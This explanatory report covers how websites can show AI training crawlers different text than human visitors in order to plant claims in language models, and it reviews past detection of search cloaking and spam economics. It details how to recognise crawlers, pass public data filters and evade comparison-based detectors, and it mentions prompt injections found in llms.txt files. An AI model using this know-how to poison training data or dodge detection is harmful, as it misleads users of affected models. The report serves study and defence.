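# Altering Web Pages for AI Crawlers to Influence Language Models

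## How web pages become training data and how a site can alter what a crawler sees

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting text, and much of that text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers collect it by requesting pages much as a browser does and saving what comes back. A web server composes its reply to each request separately, so a site can send one page to a person and a different page to a crawler at the same address. Search engines call this cloaking, and website owners have used it on them for many years. An advertiser could use it to show crawlers praise for a product while hiding that praise from customers, so that language models train on it. A government could do the same with its account of a war.

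Text on an altered page can reach a model's answers through training, when the model learns from a stored copy of the page, or through retrieval, when the assistant looks up the page while answering a user. Most public evidence about manipulation concerns retrieval. The training route has more steps and is harder to observe.

### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a mattress maker adds a paragraph to its product page, shown only to crawlers, that praises its mattress as the best for back pain. A crawler must first fetch the page. That crawler may be CCBot, run by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of web pages for anyone to download. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample that includes a random subset of a site's pages. In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) count 2.14 billion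 pages from 33.1 million registered domains in one two-week crawl, or about 65 pages per domain. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. The mattress maker therefore cannot count on CCBot fetching a particular page in a particular month. To improve its chances, it can publish more pages and list them in a sitemap, a file of addresses that CCBot reads.

AI companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union about the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl as a source, along with the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot, which collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. The same page can therefore reach Claude through two crawlers. The training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, but that total also includes licensed data, users' conversations, machine-written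 text and printed matter, and Anthropic doesn't say what share comes from web pages.

The crawler saves the page as raw HTML, which is the text together with the code that lays it out. Crawlers cut off the ends of very long files. CCBot has cut pages off at 5 MiB since March 2025, and by default Google ignores anything after the first 15 MB of a file. Text alone rarely comes near those sizes, so the mattress paragraph would be lost only if the site put a great deal of code before it.

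What happens next at the large companies is mostly secret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (a technical and safety report) for a model of June 2026, gives deduplication and classification as examples of its cleaning methods. Open projects publish their steps in full, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put pages from Common Crawl through those behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset:

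- An extraction program reduces the HTML to plain text and throws away menus and boilerplate. A paragraph in a footer could disappear here, while the same paragraph in the middle of an article would probably stay.
- Rule-based filters drop documents whose address is on a blocklist, whose length or word length is out of bounds, or which have too many symbols or too much repetition.
- A language filter keeps a document if a classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being English and it has at least two stop words, meaning very common words such as "the".
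- A quality classifier scores the document, and the score has to pass a threshold that depends on the topic.
- Deduplication removes repeated documents.

Apart from extraction, these tests judge the document as a whole. This helps a site that inserts one paragraph into a decent article, because the paragraph passes with the rest of the article, but hurts a site that publishes the same page a thousand times. The filters are public software, so the mattress maker can test its page on them before publishing. Graf and colleagues assume their attacker can do this. A page that passes the public filters may still fail a company's private ones.

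Graf and colleagues were studying text that outsiders plant on other people's pages, such as comments, and they write its chance of reaching the training data as a product:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

"Injectable" means that the attacker can place text on the page, and "captured" means that the text is still there after crawling and extraction. For comments, the product came to a small fraction of one per cent. A site that alters its own pages can always inject text, because the owner controls them. But Graf and colleagues sampled pages that Common Crawl had already taken, whereas the owner has to wait for a crawler, so the calculation must also include the chance of a visit. If p is the resulting chance of success per page, getting n copies into the training data takes about n/p altered pages. At one success in ten, a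 hundred copies would need a thousand pages, which is trivial for a spammer with many domains but a lot for an ordinary mattress maker.

In pretraining, the model processes the whole collection and adjusts its internal weights to predict each next token. The mattress paragraph shifts the weights a little, and the finished model holds no record of where the shift came from. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. It is hard for outsiders to tell how long this process takes. Claude Opus 5 came out on 23 July 2026, and some of its training data dates from that month. Yet the software developer Simon Willison quotes instructions to the model according to which events of June 2026 fall after its training cutoff. The mismatch is probably due to datasets with different end dates. An ordinary web page is more likely to take months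 than weeks to reach a released model, and a page that misses one model can only be included in a later one.

### Training crawlers and answer fetchers

Other programs visit the same sites for other purposes. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sort them by the role that their operators document, and the main names in 2026 are these:

| Operator | Gathers training data | Builds a search index | Fetches a page for a user |
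|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | no separate crawler | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | none | none |

The programs in the last column are answer fetchers. When somebody asks ChatGPT about mattresses, ChatGPT-User may request a mattress maker's page, and the model reads it together with the question. Altered text on that page can change the answer within seconds. The answer often links to the page, so the user, a competitor or a journalist can open it. The influence ends when the page changes or the assistant picks another source.

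Unlike retrieved text, text in training data has no effect until a later model comes out. It can then influence answers for as long as that model is in use, with no citation for anybody to follow, which makes it attractive to someone with something to hide. It is less practical for advertisers. With retrieval, they can ask the assistant a question, see whether the product comes up, and rewrite the page the same day. With training data, they wait months for a model and then have no good way of telling whether the planted text, a newspaper review or chance changed the answer.

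Answer fetchers also reach pages that search crawlers rarely visit. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) examined four weeks of logs from Glasp, a site with summary pages for YouTube videos. Of the pages that ChatGPT-User fetched, 57.8% had received no visit from Google's or Bing's crawler in roughly the preceding four weeks. The data come from one unusual site, and the researchers warn that pages without a recent crawler visit may still be in the search indexes. They did not count training crawlers. If training crawlers visit no more often than search crawlers, a page like this can be used in an answer today and still be missing from the next training set.

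The roles overlap more than the table suggests. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for search and training, so text the site meant for one purpose can end up serving the other. Google-Extended is only a name that a site can use to refuse the use of its pages for Gemini. It has no user-agent string, and Google fetches the pages with its ordinary crawlers, so a site cannot identify by name the visits that feed Gemini's training. To reach Gemini with crawler-only text, a site would have to cloak against Google's general crawlers and risk its place in Google Search.

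### How a site recognises a crawler

A web request normally includes a user-agent string that identifies the client. GPTBot and CCBot give their names in this string, so a site can treat them differently from browsers by adding a few lines to its server configuration. However, anyone can copy these names, and Common Crawl warns that other crawlers falsely identify themselves as CCBot.

The network address behind the request is much harder to fake. OpenAI publishes a separate list of addresses for each of its crawlers, and Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl publish lists too. Google and Common Crawl also describe a two-step check. The site looks up the host name registered for the address and confirms that it belongs to the operator's domain. It then looks up that host name and confirms that it points back to the same address. The second step is needed because an impostor can attach any host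 name to their own address but cannot make Google's domain point to it.

Crawler operators publish their user-agent strings and IP addresses so that sites can keep impostors out, but a cloaking site can use the same details to decide which visitors get the altered page. A researcher who copies GPTBot's user-agent string will get the altered page from a site that checks only the string, but the ordinary page from a site that checks addresses. Common Crawl's archive is public, so anyone can avoid this problem for CCBot by comparing the archived page with the one in a browser. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can check what GPTBot and ClaudeBot received.

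Some crawlers do not identify themselves, so a site has to recognise them by their behaviour. Programs differ in how they open an encrypted connection, such as in which encryption methods they offer and in what order. This pattern, known as a connection fingerprint, can reveal that a visitor with Chrome's user-agent string is a script. It is better at identifying the kind of software than the company behind it.

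Another sign is whether the visitor runs the page's JavaScript, the programs that a browser executes after loading a page. CCBot does not, according to *Common Crawl*, an entry in the vendor Siteline's directory of crawlers. A site can therefore target CCBot without having to identify it. The site sends every visitor the same HTML, including a planted paragraph, and a script deletes that paragraph in people's browsers. This is strictly hidden text rather than cloaking, since every visitor receives the same file, and it is easier to catch because anyone can read the page's source.

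### What a site can do once it knows

The mildest response is to ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a public text file that lists which crawlers may visit which paths. The file cannot enforce its rules. Mehri and colleagues quote the technical standard, under which these rules "are not a form of access authorization", and cite a controlled study in which crawlers complied less as the rules grew stricter. A workshop report that the RFC Editor published in April 2026 distinguishes such stated preferences from active measures such as paywalls and blocking by address or user agent.

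Anthropic promises that all three of its crawlers will obey robots.txt. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, on the grounds that a person asked for the page. OpenAI takes a similar position. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, the company removed wording on 9 December 2025 that had required ChatGPT-User to follow the file.

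On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a shared way for websites to opt out of AI training. A site adds a robots.txt rule that names a use, AI training, in place of a crawler. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will start supporting the opt-out on 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to follow early that year. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will add support "in the coming months". Anthropic began recognising the opt-out on the day of the announcement and is extending support across its services, though a rule that names ClaudeBot still takes priority.

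None of this hinders a site that wants its text in training data, and it may even help. Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, according to research that Mehri and colleagues cite. Each restriction removes text that would otherwise compete with planted text.

A site that does answer the crawler can shorten the page, as a publisher might by sending only the opening of an article. It can also replace the page, or leave it as it is and add text. A manipulator would naturally choose to add text, because filters judge whole documents. Many sites also write for machines openly, by posting an llms.txt file that serves as a public guide to the site for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads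 them. Common Crawl also courts marketers. Its post *From SEO to AIO* explains why businesses need their content in training data, and it offers a free guide to staying visible in its crawl.

### What has to go right for the manipulator

Planting text is cheap. To profit from it by way of training, an advertiser or a propagandist needs all of the following:

1. A training crawler takes the altered page.
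2. The planted text survives extraction, filtering and deduplication.
3. Training on it changes what the model writes.
4. The change survives post-training.
5. People who read the answers act on them.
6. The gain exceeds the cost of the work and of any penalty.

Publishing many pages can make up for some being missed by crawlers or removed by filters. It does less to influence the model itself, because planted text competes with everything else in the training data on the same subject. There is already an enormous amount of text about a famous car brand, but there may be almost none about an unknown mattress maker. Graf and colleagues also found that post-training weakened a planted preference, and did so more in larger models. Publishing more pages also doesn't help if nobody asks the model about the product.

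Retrieval does not require the second, third and fourth conditions as stated here, because the assistant only has to fetch the page and use it. A chatbot repeating a claim from a page it has just read is therefore good evidence about retrieval but almost none about training.

Advertisers and propagandists differ on the last two conditions. An advertiser needs sales, and needs to trace enough of them to the planted text to justify doing it again. A state that wants to spread its version of events can spend for years without such proof. The penalty also depends on which crawler the site targets. A site that cloaks its pages for Googlebot risks losing search traffic, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl list no penalty in their crawler documentation for sites that send their training crawlers a different page.

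## Cloaking against search engines and how it was detected

A site that cloaks against a search engine usually has the opposite aim from the mattress maker's. It shows the crawler a harmless page full of popular search terms, so that the page ranks well, and shows people who click on the result a different page that earns money. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011), a study of Google, Yahoo and Bing results, says search marketers have used the word "cloaking" since at least 1999. It quotes a trade journalist who wrote in 2000 that every major performance-based firm he knew of used cloaking.

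On 3 May 2011, researchers searched Google for "bethenney frankel twitter", a popular query about a television personality. The eighth result showed an excerpt about her, taken from the page the site had served to Google's crawler, Googlebot. When the researchers clicked the result on a Windows computer, a chain of redirects took them to an advertisement for fake antivirus software. When they requested the same address while identifying themselves as Googlebot, the site sent them to its ordinary home page, apparently because the request did not come from Google's network.

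### The signals that cloakers used

Because anyone can copy Googlebot's user-agent string, many cloakers also checked visitors' network addresses or host names, a test that investigators outside Google could not easily pass. Cloakers also had to hide from people who inspected suspicious pages in an ordinary browser. A browser normally sends a site the address of the page the visitor came from, called the referrer. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) described spammers who used this information to show spam only to visitors arriving from a search engine. In October 2006, one address on a University of Virginia message board returned a page stuffed with keywords to crawlers, a page of advertisements to people who clicked through from a search, and a bogus page to anyone who went straight to the address. The same trick hides a break-in from a site's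 owner, who rarely reaches their own pages through a search.

Cloaking could also be detected by running a page's scripts. A crawler that did not run JavaScript would index the keyword page, while in a browser a script on that page would immediately load a different one. The server or a refresh instruction in the HTML can also redirect visitors. Wang and Ma proposed comparing the redirects that different visitors receive. However, a cloaker can avoid redirects by inserting the profitable material into the page at the same address, or by sending the crawler an error message.

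By 2016 all this was available as software. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained and analyzed ten cloaking packages from underground sellers, priced from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's IP address, user-agent string and referrer. Of those six, four looked up host names, four checked the visitor's country and three tested for JavaScript. Two turned away anyone who came back within a set time, and two required a sequence of actions, such as a click within a few minutes of arriving.

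Some cloaking packages came with lists of IP addresses. One list cost $350 a year, was never more than half a day out of date, and held 54,166 addresses, mostly of search engines' crawlers. Another covered more than 51 million addresses at 122 organisations, including security companies, hosting providers and universities, probably to keep investigators away. A site that aims text at GPTBot or ClaudeBot needs only those crawlers' addresses, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish for free.

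### Why a detector needs several copies

To find cloaking, a detector has to compare what a crawler receives with what a browser receives. It can't rely on the crawler's copy alone, because a spammer can fill that copy with respectable text taken from CNN or Wikipedia, as Wu and Davison explained in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006). One copy of each is not enough, because many pages change between visits, such as a college home page that features a different professor every time it loads.

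Suppose the mattress maker's page has a fixed description and one customer review, which the server picks at random. Each review contains 20 words that appear nowhere else on the page. A detector fetches the page four times, alternating between a crawler's name and a browser's, and gets the copies C1, B1, C2 and B2, each with a different review. Any two copies then differ by 40 words, 20 from each review. Now the mattress maker adds a paragraph for crawlers only, with 30 words of its own:

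| Copies compared | Words that differ, honest page | Words that differ, page with crawler-only paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 (both crawler) | 40 | 40 |
| B1 and B2 (both browser) | 40 | 40 |
| C1 and B1 | 40 | 70 |
| C2 and B2 | 40 | 70 |

A detector that fetched only C1 and B1 would find a difference in both cases but could not tell whether 40 or 70 words was a lot for this page. Comparing C1 with C2 shows that the page ordinarily changes by 40 words, which leaves 30 to explain. Those 30 words appear in both crawler copies and in neither browser copy, whereas each review appears in only one copy.

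Comparing two crawler copies and two browser copies can still produce a false alarm. If the server picks at random from four reviews, the chance that both crawler copies get the same review and neither browser copy does is 1/4 × (3/4)², or about 14%. That review would then look like text served only to crawlers. With three copies of each kind, the chance falls to (1/4)² × (3/4)³, which is less than 3%, but each extra copy requires another visit.

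### The detectors from 2005 to 2017

Wu and Davison first tried this comparison in a 2005 workshop paper. They collected 47,170 pages from Google's top 200 results for 257 popular queries, and looked for words that both crawler copies contained and both browser copies lacked, or the reverse. They counted a page as cloaked if it had more than eight such words. This rule flagged 4,083 pages, or about 9%. They checked small samples by hand and estimated the rule's precision (the share of flagged pages that really did differ) at about 90% and its recall (the share of differing pages that it flagged) at about 88%.

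But the crawler's copy of a page can differ for innocent reasons. Many sites leave out advertisements or session identifiers, and search engines allow this. Wu and Davison inspected 100 of the flagged pages and judged that 33 were manipulating rankings and 35 were acceptable. They could not decide about the other 32.

Their 2006 detector therefore had to judge the purpose of a difference between copies, using fewer visits. It fetched each page once as a crawler and once as a browser, and kept the page only if the crawler's copy had more than three words that the browser's copy lacked. For those pages it fetched a second pair of copies and took 162 measurements, such as the number of links and the words in the title. A classifier trained on hand-labelled pages then made the decision. Over five random splits of 1,285 such pages, precision averaged 93% and recall 85%.

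Wu and Davison then ran the detector on 4.38 million URLs from the Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites. The filter kept 8.3% of the pages, and they estimated that just over 1% of the directory cloaked to manipulate rankings. In a hand-checked sample, precision was 91.5% with four copies of each page and 77% with two. Since the detector imitated only Googlebot's name, the estimate leaves out sites that identified Googlebot by its IP address.

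Later in 2006 Chellapilla and Chickering at Microsoft used what Wang and colleagues call a similar framework, but turned the comparison into a ratio:

score = min(C1–B1, C2–B2) / max(C1–C2, B1–B2)

Here C1–B1 is the difference between those two copies, divided by their combined length so that long pages would not score higher just for being long. Without that adjustment, the honest mattress page scores 40/40 = 1 and the altered one 70/40 = 1.75. In practice, the ratio helped less than knowing the query. Among pages whose text kept varying, 98.5% were spam if they came from the queries that earned the most advertising money, compared with 73.1% for the most popular queries. Requiring a higher ratio barely improved the first figure, and it raised the second only by letting some spam go undetected.

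None of these researchers could send requests from Google's network, but Wang and colleagues argued that this mattered little for the scams they were looking for. Their system, Dagger, visited each search result as a person clicking through from Google, as Googlebot, and as a person arriving directly. A scam site has to show the scam to customers and the keyword page to the real Googlebot. If it recognises a fake Googlebot, it can send the scam page, which risks exposing the scam to security crawlers. It can also send the keyword page or a harmless third page, but either one reveals the cloaking because it differs from the page the customer got.

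To test the argument, they fetched 20,000 cloaked addresses again through Google Translate, whose requests come from Google's network. More than half of the sites were checking host names, and Dagger had caught all of them. This is limited evidence, because the sample contained only pages already known to be cloaked and so could not reveal any that Dagger had missed.

Dagger needed only one crawler copy of each page because it also used the excerpts that search engines print in their results, which come from what the real crawler received. It dropped pages whose crawler and browser copies were nearly the same, then pages whose browser copy contained most of the excerpt, and finally pages whose HTML structure matched in both copies. Of the pages it flagged, 29 of 317 on Google and 9 of 75 on Yahoo were benign, though even these sites had sent crawlers different content.

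Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, could use the company's own network addresses. They fetched every page with 11 combinations of browser and network, including home and mobile connections, and repeated each fetch three times. Their classifier compared the differences between combinations with the differences between repeated visits by the same combination. This is the same comparison as in the mattress table, extended to images, page structure, redirects and topics. The classifier was right on 95.5% of 94,946 labelled pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of legitimate pages. The test was probably easier than detecting cloaking on the open web, since all the cloaked examples were shops selling counterfeit luxury goods and the legitimate pages came from the million most popular sites.

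Even a home connection can end up on a cloaker's list. Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, got around this by taking the browser copy from the customer's own browser. A server fetches the page several times as a crawler and reduces each copy to a 64-bit fingerprint, made so that similar texts have similar fingerprints. An extension in Chrome does the same for the page on the user's screen, and in simplified form it raises an alarm when

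d − R > μ + Tσ

Here d is the number of bits by which the user's fingerprint differs from the typical crawler fingerprint, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the page's ordinary variation. T sets how unusual a difference must be, and R allows for constant, harmless differences, such as advertisements that only people see.

In a test on 6,503 pages, which excluded pages whose copies were identical, the system caught 97.1% of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal ones. Even this low false-positive rate is a problem when cloaking is rare. Among a million pages whose copies differ, a thousand of them cloaked, the system would correctly flag 971 pages and wrongly flag almost 3,000.

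### How common cloaking was and how long it lasted

Three of the studies compared queries that attract money or spam with queries that are merely popular:

| Study | Lucrative or spam-prone queries | Popular queries |
|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and Chickering, 2006 | 10% of results | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2011, Google only | 9.4% (pharmacy) | 1.1% (trending topics, to early May) |
| Duan and colleagues, 2017 | 2% | 0.36% |

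The rows do not show a decline over time, because each team chose its own queries and defined cloaking differently. Invernizzi and colleagues found cloaking in 11.7% of top-100 results for luxury brands, and in 4.9% of advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile software. Within each row, cloaking was more common for lucrative queries. Some queries far exceeded the average; on Google, 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median pharmacy query.

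Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between pharmacy and trending queries to time. Drug names stay the same for years, so a cloaker can work on a page's ranking for months, while a trending topic is over within days. Text for training crawlers also takes a long time to have an effect, which should favour the same kind of stable product. A data company looking for crawler-only text could therefore start with pages about things people buy, although this would miss most propaganda.

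Cloaked results tended to disappear faster than ordinary ones. For trending queries, nearly 40% of cloaked results had dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. For pharmacy queries, only 30% of cloaked results had disappeared from Google after two days, and 10% from Yahoo. These figures may overstate how well the search engines detected cloaking, since pages can also drop out for other reasons.

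The pages themselves lasted longer, and more than 80% were still cloaking after seven days, when the measurement stopped. A training crawler could still have collected pages that had dropped out of the search results, because they remained on the web.

### What changes when the crawler gathers training data

Search cloaking showed the harmful page to people. Duan and colleagues built their system on this fact, writing that they "trust what spiders see and distrust what users see" (a spider is a crawler). Every sale also needed a customer to click through, and that customer could complain or could be a researcher. Crawler-only text shows the harmful copy to the crawler instead, so visitors to the mattress maker's site get an honest page and have nothing to report.

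The argument that defended Dagger also fails here. If the mattress maker checks IP addresses, an investigator posing as GPTBot gets two matching copies and wrongly concludes that the site does not cloak. A scam site could not show the investigator matching clean copies without also hiding the scam from its customers, but the mattress maker loses nothing by doing so, because only the real GPTBot has to receive the paragraph.

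Google's results page let anyone see an excerpt of what Googlebot had received, which gave outside investigators something to check. Of the training crawlers discussed here, only CCBot offers anything comparable, through its public archive.

Search engines also had the advantage of being able to recheck pages. An index needs constant refreshing, so a search engine that suspects a page of cloaking can fetch it again while posing as an ordinary browser, then remove it before more users see it. A page in a training set may be years old when somebody first doubts it, and by then the site may have deleted the paragraph or closed. Even if the page is still online, a difference between the crawled copy and the current page is weak evidence of cloaking, since research that Wu and Davison cite found that about 40% of pages changed within a week. The browser copy used for comparison therefore has to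 date from about the same time as the crawl.

An AI company could arrange this because it controls the crawler and knows when each visit took place, but it would have to fetch the browser copies from addresses that nobody associates with it. Fetching three extra copies of all 2.14 billion pages in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's in August 2026 would take 6.4 billion more requests. Wu and Davison's two-step method would take about 2.5 billion if its filter again kept 8.3% of pages, which would still more than double the crawl. Checking one page on each of the 33.1 million domains would take only about 100 million requests. That would catch sites that treat crawlers differently on every page, but could easily miss a site that alters only a few pages.

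The later detectors are also not sensitive enough for this job. They looked for blatant differences between copies of a page and treated small ones as noise. Dagger discarded a page if 10% or less of its text differed between the copies, so it would have missed a 50-word paragraph added to a 1,000-word article. Cloaker Catcher is even more tolerant. Its allowance R for text is 15 of the 64 bits, and the same paragraph would change only four or five. If the number of distinct phrases grows in proportion to length, the added text would have to be about four-fifths as long as the original page to use up the allowance.

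Wu and Davison's older rule, which counts words that only the crawler received, would flag the paragraph. Their classifier might then miss it, because it had learned to recognise lists of keywords in page headers and titles, and a fluent paragraph of praise contains none. A detector for training data would need to check whether the extra text makes a claim that the version shown to people lacks. It would then flag a sentence calling the mattress the best for back pain, but not a missing advertisement or a shortened article.

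## Pharmacy and counterfeit-goods spam: income, costs and interventions

Sellers of unlicensed drugs and counterfeit handbags relied heavily on cloaking, and researchers have unusually good figures for what they earned. Much of the evidence comes from a feud between two Russian groups. One ran the online pharmacy businesses GlavMed and SpamIt, and the other ran RX-Promotion. Each side, or its sympathisers, broke into the other's systems and released records, which together cover more than $185 million in sales. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed these records in *PharmaLeaks* (2012). They had bought from all three businesses in earlier studies and found all those orders in the databases, so the records are probably genuine.

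### From a hacked page to a delivered parcel

Each of these pharmacies ran an affiliate programme, which paid independent advertisers, called affiliates, a commission on the sales they brought in, typically 30–40% of each sale. The programme supplied the storefronts, took the payments and arranged for suppliers, usually in India, to ship the pills. SpamIt's affiliates mainly sent e-mail, while most of GlavMed's manipulated search results.

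Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011), in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, followed the search route. Over nine months they sent Google 218 drug-related queries a day and collected the top 64 results for each. About a third of the results belonged to hacked sites that redirected visitors to pharmacies. A sale went roughly like this:

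1. An affiliate broke into a respectable site, often a university's, and added code that sent search crawlers the original page plus drug phrases and links.
2. Somebody searched for "cialis without prescription" and clicked on that site. The code read the query from the referrer and redirected the visitor, often through an intermediate site, to a pharmacy. Anyone who typed in the address, as the site's owner would, got the original page.
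3. The customer chose some pills and entered card details on a separate payment site. Of 150 pharmacies that the researchers checked, 94 shared just 21 payment sites.
4. The programme's bank collected the money from the customer's bank through Visa or another card network.
5. The programme credited the affiliate with a commission and paid for the pills and postage.

Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods reached customers in much the same way, though probably without open affiliate programmes. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked 100 search terms for each of 16 brands or product types over eight months. It found 27,008 doorways (sites that catch search traffic and pass it on) leading to 7,484 stores. In the five worst-affected categories, doorways at times made up 31% to 42% of the top 100 results.

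Most buyers received a parcel. One supplier of counterfeit goods had left its shipping records open to anyone with an order number, and the researchers collected 279,000 records covering nine months. About 256,000 orders arrived, authorities seized 19,000 in transit, and customers returned only 1,319. In the pharmacy trade, repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's revenue.

### Who made money

Between January 2007 and April 2010, GlavMed took $81 million from 584,199 customers. Drugs for erectile dysfunction and related products brought in three-quarters of its drug revenue. The pharmacies often charged less than a fifth of the price at a legitimate retailer.

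Very few affiliates earned much. In each of the three programmes, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75% to 90% of the revenue. The median GlavMed affiliate earned $292 a year. The highest earner in all the records made $4.6 million through web advertising rather than e-mail.

This arrangement suited the programmes, because they paid affiliates a share of the proceeds only when a sale was completed. Hundreds of affiliates tried different tricks at their own expense, so a programme did not have to know in advance which ones would fool Google.

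### How many visitors bought something

E-mail spammers needed to send enormous numbers of messages. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues tracked about 1.5% of the output of Storm, a network of hijacked computers, including 347.6 million pharmacy e-mails over 19 days. According to Dries Buytaert's summary of the study, about one in every 12.5 million e-mails led to a sale, which would be about 28 sales in total.

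People who search for a drug already want it, so far more of them should buy. How many more is hard to establish from outside. Leontiadis and colleagues estimated that hacked sites received 20 million visits a month from drug searches. The shared payment sites received 855,000 visits a month, of which they attributed three-quarters to pharmacies:

0.75 × 855,000 / 20,000,000 = 3.2%

If only one in ten visitors to a payment site completed the purchase, the rate would be 0.3%. That is much more plausible than 3.2%, which would mean the pharmacies received about 640,000 orders a month, the same number as 37 businesses the size of GlavMed combined.

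A separate method also points to a smaller market. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues inferred order volume from order numbers, which many stores assign in sequence. If a researcher places two orders a week apart and the numbers differ by 500, the store has taken about 500 orders that week. They estimated that seven leading pharmacy programmes together took about 86,000 orders a month. McCoy and colleagues later checked the method against the leaked databases. It had overcounted because some customers gave up before paying and banks declined some cards, and the true number of orders was 8% to 35% lower. However, the average order was larger than the $100 the earlier study had assumed, so its approach still estimated revenue to within about 13%.

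The best direct measurement of the order rate for search traffic comes from a single store selling counterfeit Chanel bags. *Search + Seizure* combined order numbers with the store's visitor statistics, which had been left open to the public. In July and August 2014, the store received 93,509 visits and roughly one order for every 151 visits, or 0.7%. The order numbers include unpaid orders, so the rate of paid orders was probably a little lower.

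### From 100,000 visits to a profit

None of these studies has every figure for one business, so the calculation below combines the Chanel store's conversion rate, GlavMed's average order of $115, and the costs in RX-Promotion's accounts for March to September 2010. It assumes that 80% of orders led to a payment, which is within the range in the leaked databases.

| Step | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
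| Visits to the store | | 100,000 |
| Orders started | 1 per 151 visits | 662 |
| Orders paid for | 80% | 530 |
| Revenue | $115 per order | $61,000 |
| Affiliate's commission | 38.1% of revenue | $23,200 |
| Pills and postage | 17.6% | $10,700 |
| Card processing | 13.2% | $8,000 |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% | $1,200 |
| Overheads, including staff, domains and fines | 12.8% | $7,800 |
| Left for the programme | about 16% | $10,000 |

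On these figures, the affiliate earns 23 cents per visit and the programme earns 10 cents. If only 0.3% of visitors buy, these earnings fall to about 13 cents and 6 cents. The programme's margin is consistent with the estimate GlavMed's managers gave in conversations with each other, which put their own net revenue at 10% to 20%.

Affiliates had to spend some of their 23 cents on breaking into sites and keeping them hacked, but this was probably cheap. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated an influential network of hacked sites used for search spam. The network was modest in size and few sites joined or left it, which suggested that defenders were putting little pressure on it. Leontiadis and colleagues found that the median hacked site kept redirecting visitors from search results for 47 days, and the median hacked university site did so for 113 days.

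### Demotion, warning labels and seized domains

A search engine can reduce a spammer's income by moving the spammer's doorways down the results, where fewer people click on them. The clearest case in *Search + Seizure* is a campaign the researchers called KEY. In December 2013 most of its doorways fell out of Google's top 100, and Google labelled half of those that remained as hacked. Orders at its stores soon slowed, and the stores then stopped processing purchases. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the doorways or the campaign had stopped promoting them, so this is only suggestive evidence that demotion works.

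Partial demotion may not be enough. In March 2014 another campaign had almost no doorways in the top ten results but hundreds in the top 100, and its stores kept taking orders at a high rate.

Google's warning, "This site may be hacked", appeared on only 2.5% of the doorway results in the study, too few to matter much, even though most of the doorways were hacked sites. Google usually labeled only a site's home page, while the spam was often on other pages. Labeling those pages too would have raised the number of warnings by 49%, but most results would still have had none. Where the researchers could measure the delay, the doorway had been running for an average of between 13 and 32 days before the label appeared. Users could also click through despite the warning.

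Brand owners instead asked courts to take away the stores' domain names, and seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years. Yet the seizures the researchers observed in search results covered only 290 of the 7,484 stores, or 3.9%. Those stores had been trading for about two months on average before the seizure.

When a seizure did hit a busy store, sales fell. On 9 February 2014 one campaign lost the domain of a store that sold counterfeit Abercrombie clothes in Britain, and new orders dropped at once. Within 24 hours the campaign had pointed its doorways at a new domain. Sellers redirected traffic to new stores after 187 of the 290 seizures, on average within one or two weeks. When brand owners seized the Chanel store's first domain on 11 July, its doorways were already sending customers to its second.

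Replacing a domain cost the seller a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. At the 10 cents per visit in the calculation above, a store as busy as the Chanel one would earn back the $10 for a new domain in less than two hours.

Leontiadis and colleagues proposed two more selective approaches. One was to clean up the most prominent hacked sites, which could remove a large share of the traffic because the top 1% of hacked sites accounted for 32% of the spam's visibility. The other was to remove intermediate sites. Removing any one of 103 such sites would have cut some hacked sites off from the rest of the network. The researchers did not test either approach, and they expected the spammers to move the intermediate sites elsewhere.

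### Cutting off card payments

Despite all these measures, sellers could still charge customers' cards. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods from sites advertised in spam and traced the payments. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replicas and software in the study. The researchers suggested that closing the sellers' accounts at these banks might do more damage than going after websites.

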